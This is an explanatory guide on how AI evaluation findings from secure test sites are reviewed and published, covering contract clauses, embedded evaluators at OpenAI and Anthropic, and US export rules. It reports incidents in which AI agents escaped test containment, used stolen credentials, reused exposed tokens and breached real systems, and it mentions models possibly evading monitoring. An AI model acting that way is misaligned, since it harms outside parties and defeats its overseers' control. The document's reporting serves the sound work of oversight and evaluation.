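# Reviewing and Releasing AI Evaluation Findings from Secure Testing Environments

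## What evaluators bring out of a secure test site, and who checks it

A frontier AI evaluation is a structured test of one of the most capable AI models, or of the safeguards around it. The companies that build these models, called developers, run many such tests themselves. Evaluators are people or organizations outside the developer that do similar work, such as nonprofits, specialist firms and government institutes. They increasingly work inside secure testing environments, which are controlled rooms, devices or networks that nobody may take anything out of without a check. A finding made there reaches the public only after someone approves its release, often an employee of the company whose product it concerns.

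### What a test produces

According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses. Some tests measure what the model can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour such as lying, and some assess the company's safety protocols.

A common hacking test is the capture-the-flag exercise. The evaluator builds a simulated network, hides a piece of text (the flag) in it, gives the model some tools and records whether it gets the flag. The test produces a score and a transcript of what the model wrote, the commands it ran and their output. The model may also have written attack code, some of which may work outside the exercise.

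Assessing safeguards produces other findings, such as a description of a gap in the company's monitoring or a judgement on whether its safety argument holds up. Sometimes the developer generates the evidence and owns it before the evaluator sees it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes "methodology reviews", in which assessors examine the company's own experiments instead of repeating them, because few outsiders have the infrastructure to run them.

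The release package is everything an evaluator asks to take out or publish: conclusions, tables, transcripts, methods and evidence. Parts of it may appear in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model. NPR found that system cards can give little detail on how testers reached a result. Some evaluators also publish full reports on their own websites.

### Why testing is moving into controlled spaces

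Until recently, outside evaluators mostly saw a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. Some of the most severe risks may arise before release, while the developer is using the model internally, and many depend as much on the company's monitors and procedures as on the model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it has a stake in the conclusion.

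METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, faced the same limit when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. If a later model showed far less bad behaviour, METR could not tell from an ordinary pre-release test whether the model had improved or had merely learned to evade the monitoring. Finding out would require deep access to internal systems.

An embedded assessment is an evaluation done inside the developer's organisation with access to internal systems or staff. OpenAI signed up four organisations for such work in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems.

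A rival would want every item on that list. The most valuable item at the site is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its refusals. No report will contain the weights, but a thief can get in through the accounts and devices used to access an unreleased model, and a competitor can use enough transcripts to help train an imitation.

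Trade secrets are harder to contain, because physical security can't stop people from leaving with what they remember. People familiar with the talks between developers and evaluators told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, October 2026) that the companies fear embedded staff will carry proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another source told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk.

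The model being tested can also be more dangerous than the public version, and so can the text it produces, because evaluators who want to know its underlying capability often test it with safeguards lowered or switched off. OpenAI has given some evaluators "helpful-only" versions, which answer any request, including harmful ones.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to a pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both worked under escort, on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises. They found several vulnerabilities, and OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and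 the two groups could not disclose the redactions on their own.

### Agents that left the test site

A secure test site is also meant to keep the model in. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal hacking evaluation. OpenAI said the test ran in a highly isolated environment, where the only network access was for installing software packages through an internal proxy. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, the models used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the open internet, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to breach the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

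Two more cases from the same month happened at outside evaluators' test sites. OpenAI (2026) described both on 4 August in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set its agents a capture-the-flag exercise across three connected simulated environments. It gave them live internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. It did not explicitly tell the agents what they could and could not do online. It later counted 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model reused an access token that another company's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it tried to make a server holding attack code reachable from the internet through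 a public tunnelling service, but the setup did not work. UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour.

Staff at Irregular, a security testing firm, had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The exercise's fictional target happened to have the same name as a real domain, and a model broke into the real website.

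In its August statement, OpenAI announced a review of its own approach but set no requirements for outside testers. The review would cover how the company identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on scope, and weighs requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It would also cover isolation, credential handling, monitoring, conditions for stopping a test, and incident notification. These topics all concern containment. OpenAI addressed publication in September, when it issued seven principles for assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles would give developers time to fix findings before publication and let them request redactions.

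On 13 October 2026, scientists called for stricter isolation in an open letter. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports 463 signatories from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter calls on organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models to "initially default to air gapping" them, which means physically or logically isolating the machines from every unsecured network. The signatories also want an international body to set standards for safer ways of giving models outside access. Organisations would report containment failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

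Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The signatories partly agree, and called some of the breaches "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. An air gap is an engineering remedy, and one can favour it without taking a view on existential risk. Some remedy will probably be needed for a long time, because the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* says that making containment robust will take years and that capabilities are advancing much faster than computer security.

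Air-gapping makes tests less realistic. UK AISI allowed internet access because real attackers have it, and a model that scores poorly on a sealed network might do better with a search engine, so readers need to know which setup produced a score. On a sealed network, a person or device also has to carry out even a one-page summary, and someone will want to review it first. But keeping an agent off the internet is no reason to withhold a true account of what it did, and the signatories, who want the strictest containment, also want the failures published.

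### Three checks that people confuse

"It has to go through review" can mean three quite different things.

An output check is the inspection of a result before it leaves the environment, to see whether it reveals protected information. The checker normally works for the organisation that runs the environment, such as a developer or a government institute. The checker looks for protected information in the file itself, such as a password deep in a transcript or a hidden sheet in a spreadsheet. The checker must also consider disclosure risk, the chance that a released result lets someone learn protected information, alone or combined with other releases. Suppose a company has ten equally active teams. One release puts monitoring coverage at 80 per cent across all ten, and a later one puts it at 85 per cent across nine of them. Subtraction gives 35 per cent for the tenth team, which tells an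 attacker that most of that team's activity is unmonitored. It is not the checker's job to judge whether the finding is correct or will look bad in the press. The site's operator has the most to lose from a careless check, because nobody can recall a file once it is out, while an overcautious check mostly harms the evaluator, who may be left with a conclusion and no evidence for it.

In a government security review, officials look for classified information and for "controlled" information, which is unclassified but which the law allows only some people to receive, as under export rules. In the United States, the check for classified information before an author may publish is called prepublication review. An evaluator who has never handled government secrets may finish a project without going through it. Disclosure could lose the state a secret or a military advantage, and an author who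 skips a required review can face a legal penalty. Governments can also restrict access before testing begins. CNA reports that, until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked US companies from giving UK AISI early access to their models.

In developer review, the developer reads a draft report before publication to check for confidential information and errors. The contract sets the developer's rights in this review. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it reviews and approves assessors' publications for both confidentiality and accuracy. Its sample contract terms count the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, so under that wording an evaluator needs permission to publish even a score. Developers have legitimate reasons to review drafts, since they may know that a log was incomplete or may need a week to fix a vulnerability before it is made public. They also have a financial interest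 in the findings, with the leading companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations. The evaluator risks not being invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that without standards, the companies could control the access that evaluators depend on, which gives them leverage over what gets reported.

Findings that pass one check can still fail another. An evaluator may be allowed to take a table out of the test site under a confidentiality agreement but not to publish it. Publication can also stall because the developer disputes a sentence, even if that sentence contains nothing secret.

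Confusing the output check with the developer review does the most damage in an embedded assessment, where one company runs both. If its staff refuse an item "for security", the evaluator needs to know which check they are applying. If the file would leak protected information, it can often be released after someone rounds the numbers or deletes a line. If the developer claims that a finding is confidential or wrong, the evaluator can dispute the claim, but a developer who presents it as a leak problem avoids that dispute. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms between Apollo and OpenAI that are meant to limit redaction. OpenAI may request redaction of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

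### An invented release package

The following example and its figures are invented. An evaluator has tested an unreleased model inside a developer's secure testing environment, has also looked at the developer's safeguards, and asks to release eight items.

- (a) The result that the model solved 31 of 100 hacking tasks.
- (b) A table that breaks this score down by task category.
- (c) 40 transcripts of the model at work.
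- (d) A working exploit, written by the model, for software whose maker has not yet issued a patch.
- (e) A description of a flaw in the developer's monitoring, the system that watches what AI agents do inside the company.
- (f) The share of agent activity that the developer monitors.
- (g) A figure for training compute, the amount of computation that went into training the model. The developer supplied it and the evaluator did not measure it.
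- (h) The conclusion that the developer's risk claim is unsupported.

According to Constantin, OpenAI's September document defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that bears on its safety and that evidence can test. The risk claim in item (h) is such an assertion, for example that the company's monitoring would catch an agent misusing its access. "Unsupported" is weaker than "false" and means that the evaluator has looked at the evidence and found that it does not support the claim. Most of that evidence is in items (e) and (f). If those stay inside the site, the evaluator can still publish (h), but readers have to take it on trust. Item (h) is a single sentence with no code, figures or trade secrets, but the developer probably has more reason to dislike it than anything else in the package.

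## Agreeing on publication rights before testing starts

Whether an evaluator can publish item (h), the conclusion that the developer's risk claim is unsupported, depends mostly on the contract both sides sign before testing starts. That is a good time to settle the question because neither side knows whether the results will favour the developer, and the evaluator can still decline the work. After a bad result, the developer has a reason to interpret vague clauses in its own favour.

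### From full approval to no rights at all

A contract can give the developer an approval right, which lets it block publication of a text or of specified information in it. A notice right only lets the developer read the text and comment on it before publication.

Developers have the most control when the whole text, including its conclusions, needs their approval. METR published its June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on those terms, with approval required from OpenAI's communications and legal team. The case for this arrangement is that outsiders can't always recognise a secret. For example, the length of a training run may seem harmless to mention but help a rival estimate its cost. Some developers may also refuse access on any other terms. But the developer can also block sentences that contain no secrets, and for researchers in the United States, this approval power can put the legal status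 of open research at risk.

A narrower approval right covers only non-public information. The developer can strike out a figure or a passage but cannot remove or change the conclusions. In the invented package, it could remove the monitoring details (e) and (f) and the compute figure (g), but not the conclusion (h). This fits the problem fairly well if "non-public" is defined tightly. Nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so a loose definition would in effect give the developer approval over the whole text.

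With notice and comment, the developer gets the draft for a fixed period to point out mistakes, ask for changes and perhaps patch a vulnerability. The evaluator then decides what to publish, so readers can trust the report more. However, the developer can't be certain that its secrets will stay out of the report. If the evaluator misjudges what is secret and publishes it, the developer can sue for breach of confidence, but a lawsuit can't make the information secret again.

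Finally, the developer may have no rights over the text, which is roughly the case when someone tests a released model as an ordinary customer. Readers have no reason to suspect that the developer softened the report, but the tester sees only what customers see and may publish an error that a quick check with the developer would have caught.

### What developers stand to lose

Developers have some reason to fear that evaluators will pass secrets to rivals, because the same few organisations work for several developers. By mid-November 2026, for example, METR had a team inside Anthropic and an agreement to work inside OpenAI. Technology companies routinely bar the firms they hire from sharing what they learn, as Reuters noted in an October report carried by The Indian Express.

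Some confidential information also matters to the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything that bears on safety. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information on compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to show evaluators the material and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

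These are good reasons for withholding particular facts, but they don't justify control over a conclusion. An approval right is also a poor way to keep information from rivals, since it covers only what an evaluator publishes, not what the evaluator tells its next client. Separating teams addresses that risk more directly. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR's embedded team works apart even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic also keeps most details of model architecture from the team because evaluators may work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

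### OpenAI's contract terms, clause by clause

In November 2025, OpenAI published three illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. Most of the developer's control comes from how the excerpts define their terms.

The first excerpt, on publication, calls the evaluator the "Supplier" and whatever the evaluator produces the "Supplier Work Product". The evaluator may use this work product for research and academic publication on three conditions: the use must be non-commercial, it must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without OpenAI's express prior written permission, and the evaluator must submit the text for OpenAI's written approval before any publication. The last condition applies even if the text contains nothing confidential. The clause doesn't include the review's stated purposes, confidentiality and accuracy, and it doesn't limit OpenAI's grounds for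 refusal or the time it may take.

The same excerpt defines confidential information to include OpenAI's "Non-Public Models and outputs thereof" and any work product that the evaluator "created or discovered" by using them. Confidentiality agreements usually cover information that one party gives the other. This one also covers what the evaluator finds out, such as the score of 31 out of 100 in the invented package, which the developer didn't have until the evaluator measured it.

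The second excerpt is even broader. It treats all of the evaluator's work product as confidential, whether or not the model is public. The terms of the agreement are confidential too, so the evaluator can't tell readers what the contract stopped it from saying unless OpenAI consents. The exceptions cover information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator, that the evaluator already had, or that a third party was free to pass on. None of them applies to a finding from the test at the time the evaluator makes it.

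The third excerpt, which names the parties differently and may come from another agreement, is more generous. Confidentiality ends for most information two years after disclosure, although a trade secret stays protected while it remains one. Researchers may also publish non-commercial work on a generally available version of the technology without OpenAI's approval.

So the effect of releasing the model, or of waiting, depends on which wording the evaluator signed. For a score measured on the same version that the public later gets, the position is this:

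| | Before release | After release | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First excerpt | Confidential, and the text needs written approval | No longer confidential as a model output, but the text still needs approval | No time limit |
| Second excerpt | Confidential | Still confidential as work product | No time limit |
| Third excerpt | Publication needs written approval | Free for non-commercial research | Free, unless it is a trade secret |

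The phrase "the same version" can keep some outputs confidential even after a model launches. Under the first excerpt, a model only has to be public on the proposed publication date, so an evaluator can wait for the launch. But the excerpt treats "versions and snapshots" separately. An early checkpoint or a helpful-only version may never be released, and its outputs could then stay confidential permanently. The publication exception in the third excerpt likewise doesn't cover versions that OpenAI never made generally available. Evaluators often learn the most about what a model can do from these unreleased versions.

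Findings released after the two-year limit will be more useful to historians than to users, because the developer will probably have replaced the model by then, perhaps several times. The two years run from "disclosure", so it is also unclear when they begin for something the evaluator discovered itself.

OpenAI has approved reports under its review process, and it lists METR's and Irregular's work on GPT-5 and Apollo's work on the earlier o1 model as examples. These show that OpenAI often approves reports, but they can't show what happens when it badly wants to stop one, which is when an evaluator needs a contract.

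### What three companies told a survey in 2025

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked AI companies which publication arrangements applied to outside evaluators who tested a model before release. Companies could select several answers because terms might differ between evaluators.

OpenAI selected four publication options. Evaluators could publish without approval if they independently tested the deployed model. A confidentiality agreement covered results from before deployment, which evaluators could publish only after review, possible redaction and approval. OpenAI also published excerpts from evaluators' reports in its system cards, "with OpenAI having the final say" on the content, and sometimes wrote its own summary, which it showed to the evaluator first. It did not commit in advance to reproducing an independent report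 without redactions.

Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, did select that option, as well as publication without approval after release, publication after review, and publication by the company itself. These terms were more liberal on paper, but Zhipu declined to name its evaluators and wrote that it "intend[ed]" to share its model with them, so outsiders can't check its answer against any report. xAI answered that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, so the question about publication didn't apply.

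OpenAI's answers match its contract excerpts. Evaluators can publish freely about the publicly released model, but they need permission to publish anything they learn before launch, when a warning is most useful.

### The pledges and negotiations of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day, and within days OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Neither statement about editorial control rules out redaction, so an evaluator could have complete control over a report's wording and still have the supporting evidence removed.

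That month, evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. The Indian Express reports that the letter asks for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation matters for publication as much as control of findings does. METR and Redwood said they wrote and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack with some regard to the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

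In late September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that included independent evaluation among its four safety measures. The accord did not specify how to conduct the evaluations, which left publication to each private contract. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), dated 30 September, warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on development decisions.

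The private talks reportedly differed from the public pledges. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Both companies objected to these anonymous accounts, though Anthropic said only that the description did not fit "all" of its discussions. OpenAI said that it was seeking only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

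Anthropic also told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. It said it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it. This distinction is partly reasonable, because a newcomer is more likely to misread an internal log. But a newcomer also has the least bargaining power and the most to gain from pleasing the developer, and if the probation period has no end date, the developer could extend it indefinitely.

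A week later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work with access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR may also describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the material.

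METR is in the top tier of three. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, says that evaluators in the middle tier may also publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. So the evaluators who see the most may publish most freely, which would be odd if approval rights were only about secrecy. Biology is a special case because publishing details can be dangerous, but overall Anthropic's tiers seem to reflect how much it trusts an evaluator and how much it wants the public to trust the result.

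### The four assessments at OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 differ from one another too.

| Assessor | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Two reports, with redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | One report, on released models only, with redaction of non-public information |
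| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo negotiated the most detailed rules. It is sending six people for four months, and each of its reports will set out methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, which can include the evidence behind a conclusion. In return, according to the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls rights to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency"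 rights, and describes OpenAI's agreement to them as essential to the pilot. METR and Redwood had no such right in their summer pilot.

Apollo also accepted an unusual rule about what employees say. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule has a sensible purpose, because people misremember things in conversation and one engineer doesn't speak for a company. But it also lets OpenAI keep an admission by its own staff private unless Apollo finds other proof, and OpenAI controls access to much of that proof. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised,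 although it can suggest names.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is more restricted in which subjects it can cover. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December, for which OpenAI covers only the costs of compute, equipment and workspace. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it may not publish results related to internal-only models, even though it will have access to at least one. If the worst behaviour appears only in such a model, the public report can't include it. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is above management. Transluce can also publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

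METR will choose its own priorities within the selected training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment was smaller than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, had not yet been agreed.

The company Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. ITPro reports that OpenAI named its own researchers as the "primary audience" for Goodfire's findings. To thezvi, the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. The work may be very useful, but a reader shouldn't give it the same weight as a report written for the public.

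Transluce's terms differ from METR's agreement at Anthropic mainly in the range of material the developer may cut. Anthropic's redactions fall within narrow categories fixed in advance, while Transluce's terms cover "intellectual property and other non-public information", which could describe almost anything its staff see on site. Transluce and Apollo also both describe OpenAI's right as one to "request" redactions, which leaves unclear what happens if the evaluator refuses.

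### Objections to the OpenAI terms

Critics mostly objected to the assessors' limited access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

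Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI approves the members of some of the assessors' teams, chooses which of its staff they may question, and sets different conditions for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses, but these facts also appear in the assessors' own announcements. Transluce says the screening of its staff may cover security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are fair grounds, as long as having criticised the company doesn't count as a conflict of interest.

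OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and can use a process to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the access covered some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The point about standards is fair, but Anthropic had given METR considerably more a month earlier without waiting for them. We won't know how firm Anthropic's terms are until METR writes something Anthropic dislikes.

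The complaints about access matter for publication because an evaluator can publish only what it could find out. By early December, Apollo was making them itself. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Apollo can at least say all this in public, because it secured that right beforehand.

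A shared standard would make such terms easier to compare. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If all four assessors did the same, readers could see which of them had accepted a ban on discussing internal models. Publishing the conditions may also make it harder for a developer to offer one evaluator worse terms than the others, though it doesn't directly improve them.

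### Clauses to settle before access begins

An evaluator negotiating with a developer should have written answers to these points before anyone enters the building:

- Who has the last word on conclusions? The safest wording lets the developer comment on them and gives it no power to remove or change them.
- Which categories of information may the developer redact? List them, and state that the evaluator's own scores and judgements are not confidential merely because they came from an unreleased model.
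- What happens to results from checkpoints, helpful-only versions and internal models that the public never gets? If the developer won't allow details, ask for the right to publish at least the general finding.
- How many days does the developer have to respond to a draft, and does silence count as consent? Allow a separate, limited extension for patching a vulnerability.
- Must the developer give a written reason for each redaction and tie it to a listed category? Rule out redaction on the ground that a finding is unfavourable.
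- May the evaluator publish a redaction statement, saying whether the developer removed material and whether that matters to the conclusions?
- May the evaluator publish the contract's terms on access and review, and report which requests the developer refused?
- How can the evaluator use what employees say? If the developer must attest to it first, set a deadline and keep the right to report a refusal.
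- Who receives the complete report? A board committee or a government institute can act on evidence that the public can't see.
- If the two sides disagree about an item, who decides? Name an arbiter, someone independent of both, or accept that the developer will probably win.
- When does confidentiality end? Set a date for each category, and say who judges whether something is still a trade secret.
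- How will the evaluator keep its work for rival developers separate? Offering a closed team and a cooling-off period may persuade the developer to give up a broader approval right.
- If the developer ends the assessment early, may the evaluator publish what it has found so far? Payment for work already done should not depend on the answer.

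## Keeping the legal status of open research

US export controls largely exempt fundamental research, which in US policy means research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Evaluators can lose that exemption by signing a clause that lets someone else decide what they publish. The controls could then restrict who may receive certain technology and software, including a foreign colleague in the same room. Evaluators should therefore check the rules before agreeing to such a clause.

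### The directive of 1985

The principle comes from National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which the Reagan administration issued in September 1985. The administration worried that the Eastern Bloc was acquiring American technology for military use. But a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the leakage.

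The directive defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design, production and product use. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government has to classify the work, and the funding agency should decide whether to classify it before awarding the money.

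An evaluator can't rely on the directive alone. It covers federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, but a foundation or the developer may be paying for an AI evaluation. It also limits only what the government may impose, so a developer can still ask for an approval right. Two sets of regulations determine the legal consequences of agreeing to one.

### The export rules and the arms rules

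The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most commercial technology, including technology with military uses. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), technology or software that arises from fundamental research is outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish it. The research must be in science, engineering or mathematics, its results must be of a kind that researchers ordinarily publish, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". This wording dates from 2016 and was still in force in August 2026.

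The EAR test isn't limited to universities, so a nonprofit evaluator can use it. The evaluator may have to show that its work is research, because checking one company's product before launch looks a lot like product testing. An evaluator that studies a general question and routinely publishes the answers has a better case. The exclusion also covers only what the researchers intend to publish, which is a problem for private reports such as the 61 pages that METR and Redwood gave OpenAI.

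The State Department's arms regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and related technical information. Most AI evaluations won't involve either, but one that tests whether a model can help design a missile might. The definition of *Public domain* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) includes fundamental research only at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, so an independent nonprofit's research can't qualify on that basis. A university's research loses the status if the university or its researchers "accept other restrictions on publication" of the results.

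### Which reviews keep the status

The EAR allow a research sponsor to review a draft solely to check that it doesn't inadvertently reveal proprietary information that the sponsor gave the researchers. A review solely to protect patent rights is also allowed, as long as any delay to publication is temporary. Apart from these exceptions and a separate one for federal scientists, BIS treats results as "intended to be published" only to the extent that the researchers are free to publish them without restriction.

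OpenAI's sample contract terms go well beyond the exception for sponsors because they also cover what the evaluator discovers. Limiting the developer to redactions doesn't necessarily solve this. If OpenAI can insist on removing any non-public information from Transluce's report, including a flaw Transluce found itself, that looks like a restriction on results. Anthropic's narrower redaction categories are closer to what the exception allows because they mostly describe information Anthropic would have supplied.

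A notice right should be safe, since the evaluator is still free to publish. The fixed waiting period that usually comes with it is less clear, because the EAR mention a temporary delay only in connection with patents. At worst, the results would lose their status as fundamental research until the wait ended. Under the EAR, results again count as coming from fundamental research once a restriction expires or the developer lifts it, including by approving publication.

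Two uncertainties are worth raising with a lawyer. The exception refers to a review by "a sponsor of research", and a developer that provides access but no money may not count as one. The ITAR definition contains no exception for sponsors who check for their own secrets, so even a narrow clause is riskier under ITAR.

Restrictions on who may join the team can also end the exclusion. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, tells its researchers that the exclusion applies only if they haven't agreed to let a sponsor or the government approve publication, or to limit the research team by citizenship. A developer creates this problem by admitting only US citizens as evaluators, but not by screening evaluators for conflicts of interest.

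### Deemed exports and mixed-nationality teams

Under the EAR, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person counts as an export even inside the United States, where it is known as a "deemed export". BIS defines release to include conversations, written exchanges and visual inspection, so reading code on a colleague's screen can be enough. The rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs.

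A foreign person is anyone who is not a US person. According to the University of Pittsburgh, US persons include citizens, most green card holders and certain people with protected status. A deemed export to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Someone born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen is therefore treated as Canadian.

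Whether a deemed export needs a licence depends on how the regulations classify the technology, where the recipient is from and sometimes what the recipient will do with it. Information isn't subject to the EAR if it doesn't meet the legal definition of "technology", which is roughly what someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. A score of 31 out of 100 almost certainly doesn't meet that definition. Source code for an attack tool, or a detailed account of how to build a monitoring system, is more likely to meet it.

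The exclusion matters most while research is under way. Unclassified technology is outside the EAR anyway once it is freely available to the public, except for some encryption software and some files for making firearms. Sending a manuscript to co-authors or journal reviewers also counts as publishing, provided the authors intend to make the information public if the journal accepts the manuscript. But a team may work together for months before it has a manuscript. If its results no longer qualify for the exclusion, the team has to determine at each step which colleagues may see them. This would most affect the evaluators with the most international staff.

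### A university group and two clauses

Suppose a US university group studies how monitoring systems miss misbehaving AI agents. A developer pays for the work and supplies a confidential design document for its own monitor. The team consists of an American, an Indian citizen with a green card and a German on a visa. They write new testing software and use it to find a flaw in the monitor.

The developer first offers a clause that bars the group from publishing any findings without the developer's written approval. If the group signs, it accepts a restriction on all its results, and its software and technical findings become subject to the EAR. The university then has to classify the source code and determine whether releasing it to Germany needs a licence before the German researcher sees it. It may well not need one. If the developer later approves the paper, the approved material regains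 its status as open research, but anything the developer refuses to release stays subject to the EAR.

The group then proposes that the developer get 30 days to identify proprietary information that it supplied and that the draft inadvertently reveals. The group will remove that information, and the developer can't change or block anything else. Assuming that the work otherwise qualifies as fundamental research, the two clauses compare like this under the EAR:

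| | Approval over all findings | Check for supplied secrets only |
|---|---|---|
| Testing software written by the group | Subject to the EAR until the developer approves its release | Excluded, if the group intends to publish it |
| Technical account of the flaw | Subject to the EAR until the developer approves its release | Excluded, apart from details the developer supplied |
| The developer's design document | Subject to the EAR | Subject to the EAR |
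| Conclusion that the monitor misses attacks | Probably not "technology", but the developer can block it | Probably not "technology", and the group can publish it |

The narrower clause also protects the developer's secrets, since the developer can still remove anything it supplied. The developer gives up power over findings the group made itself.

### What the exclusion doesn't cover

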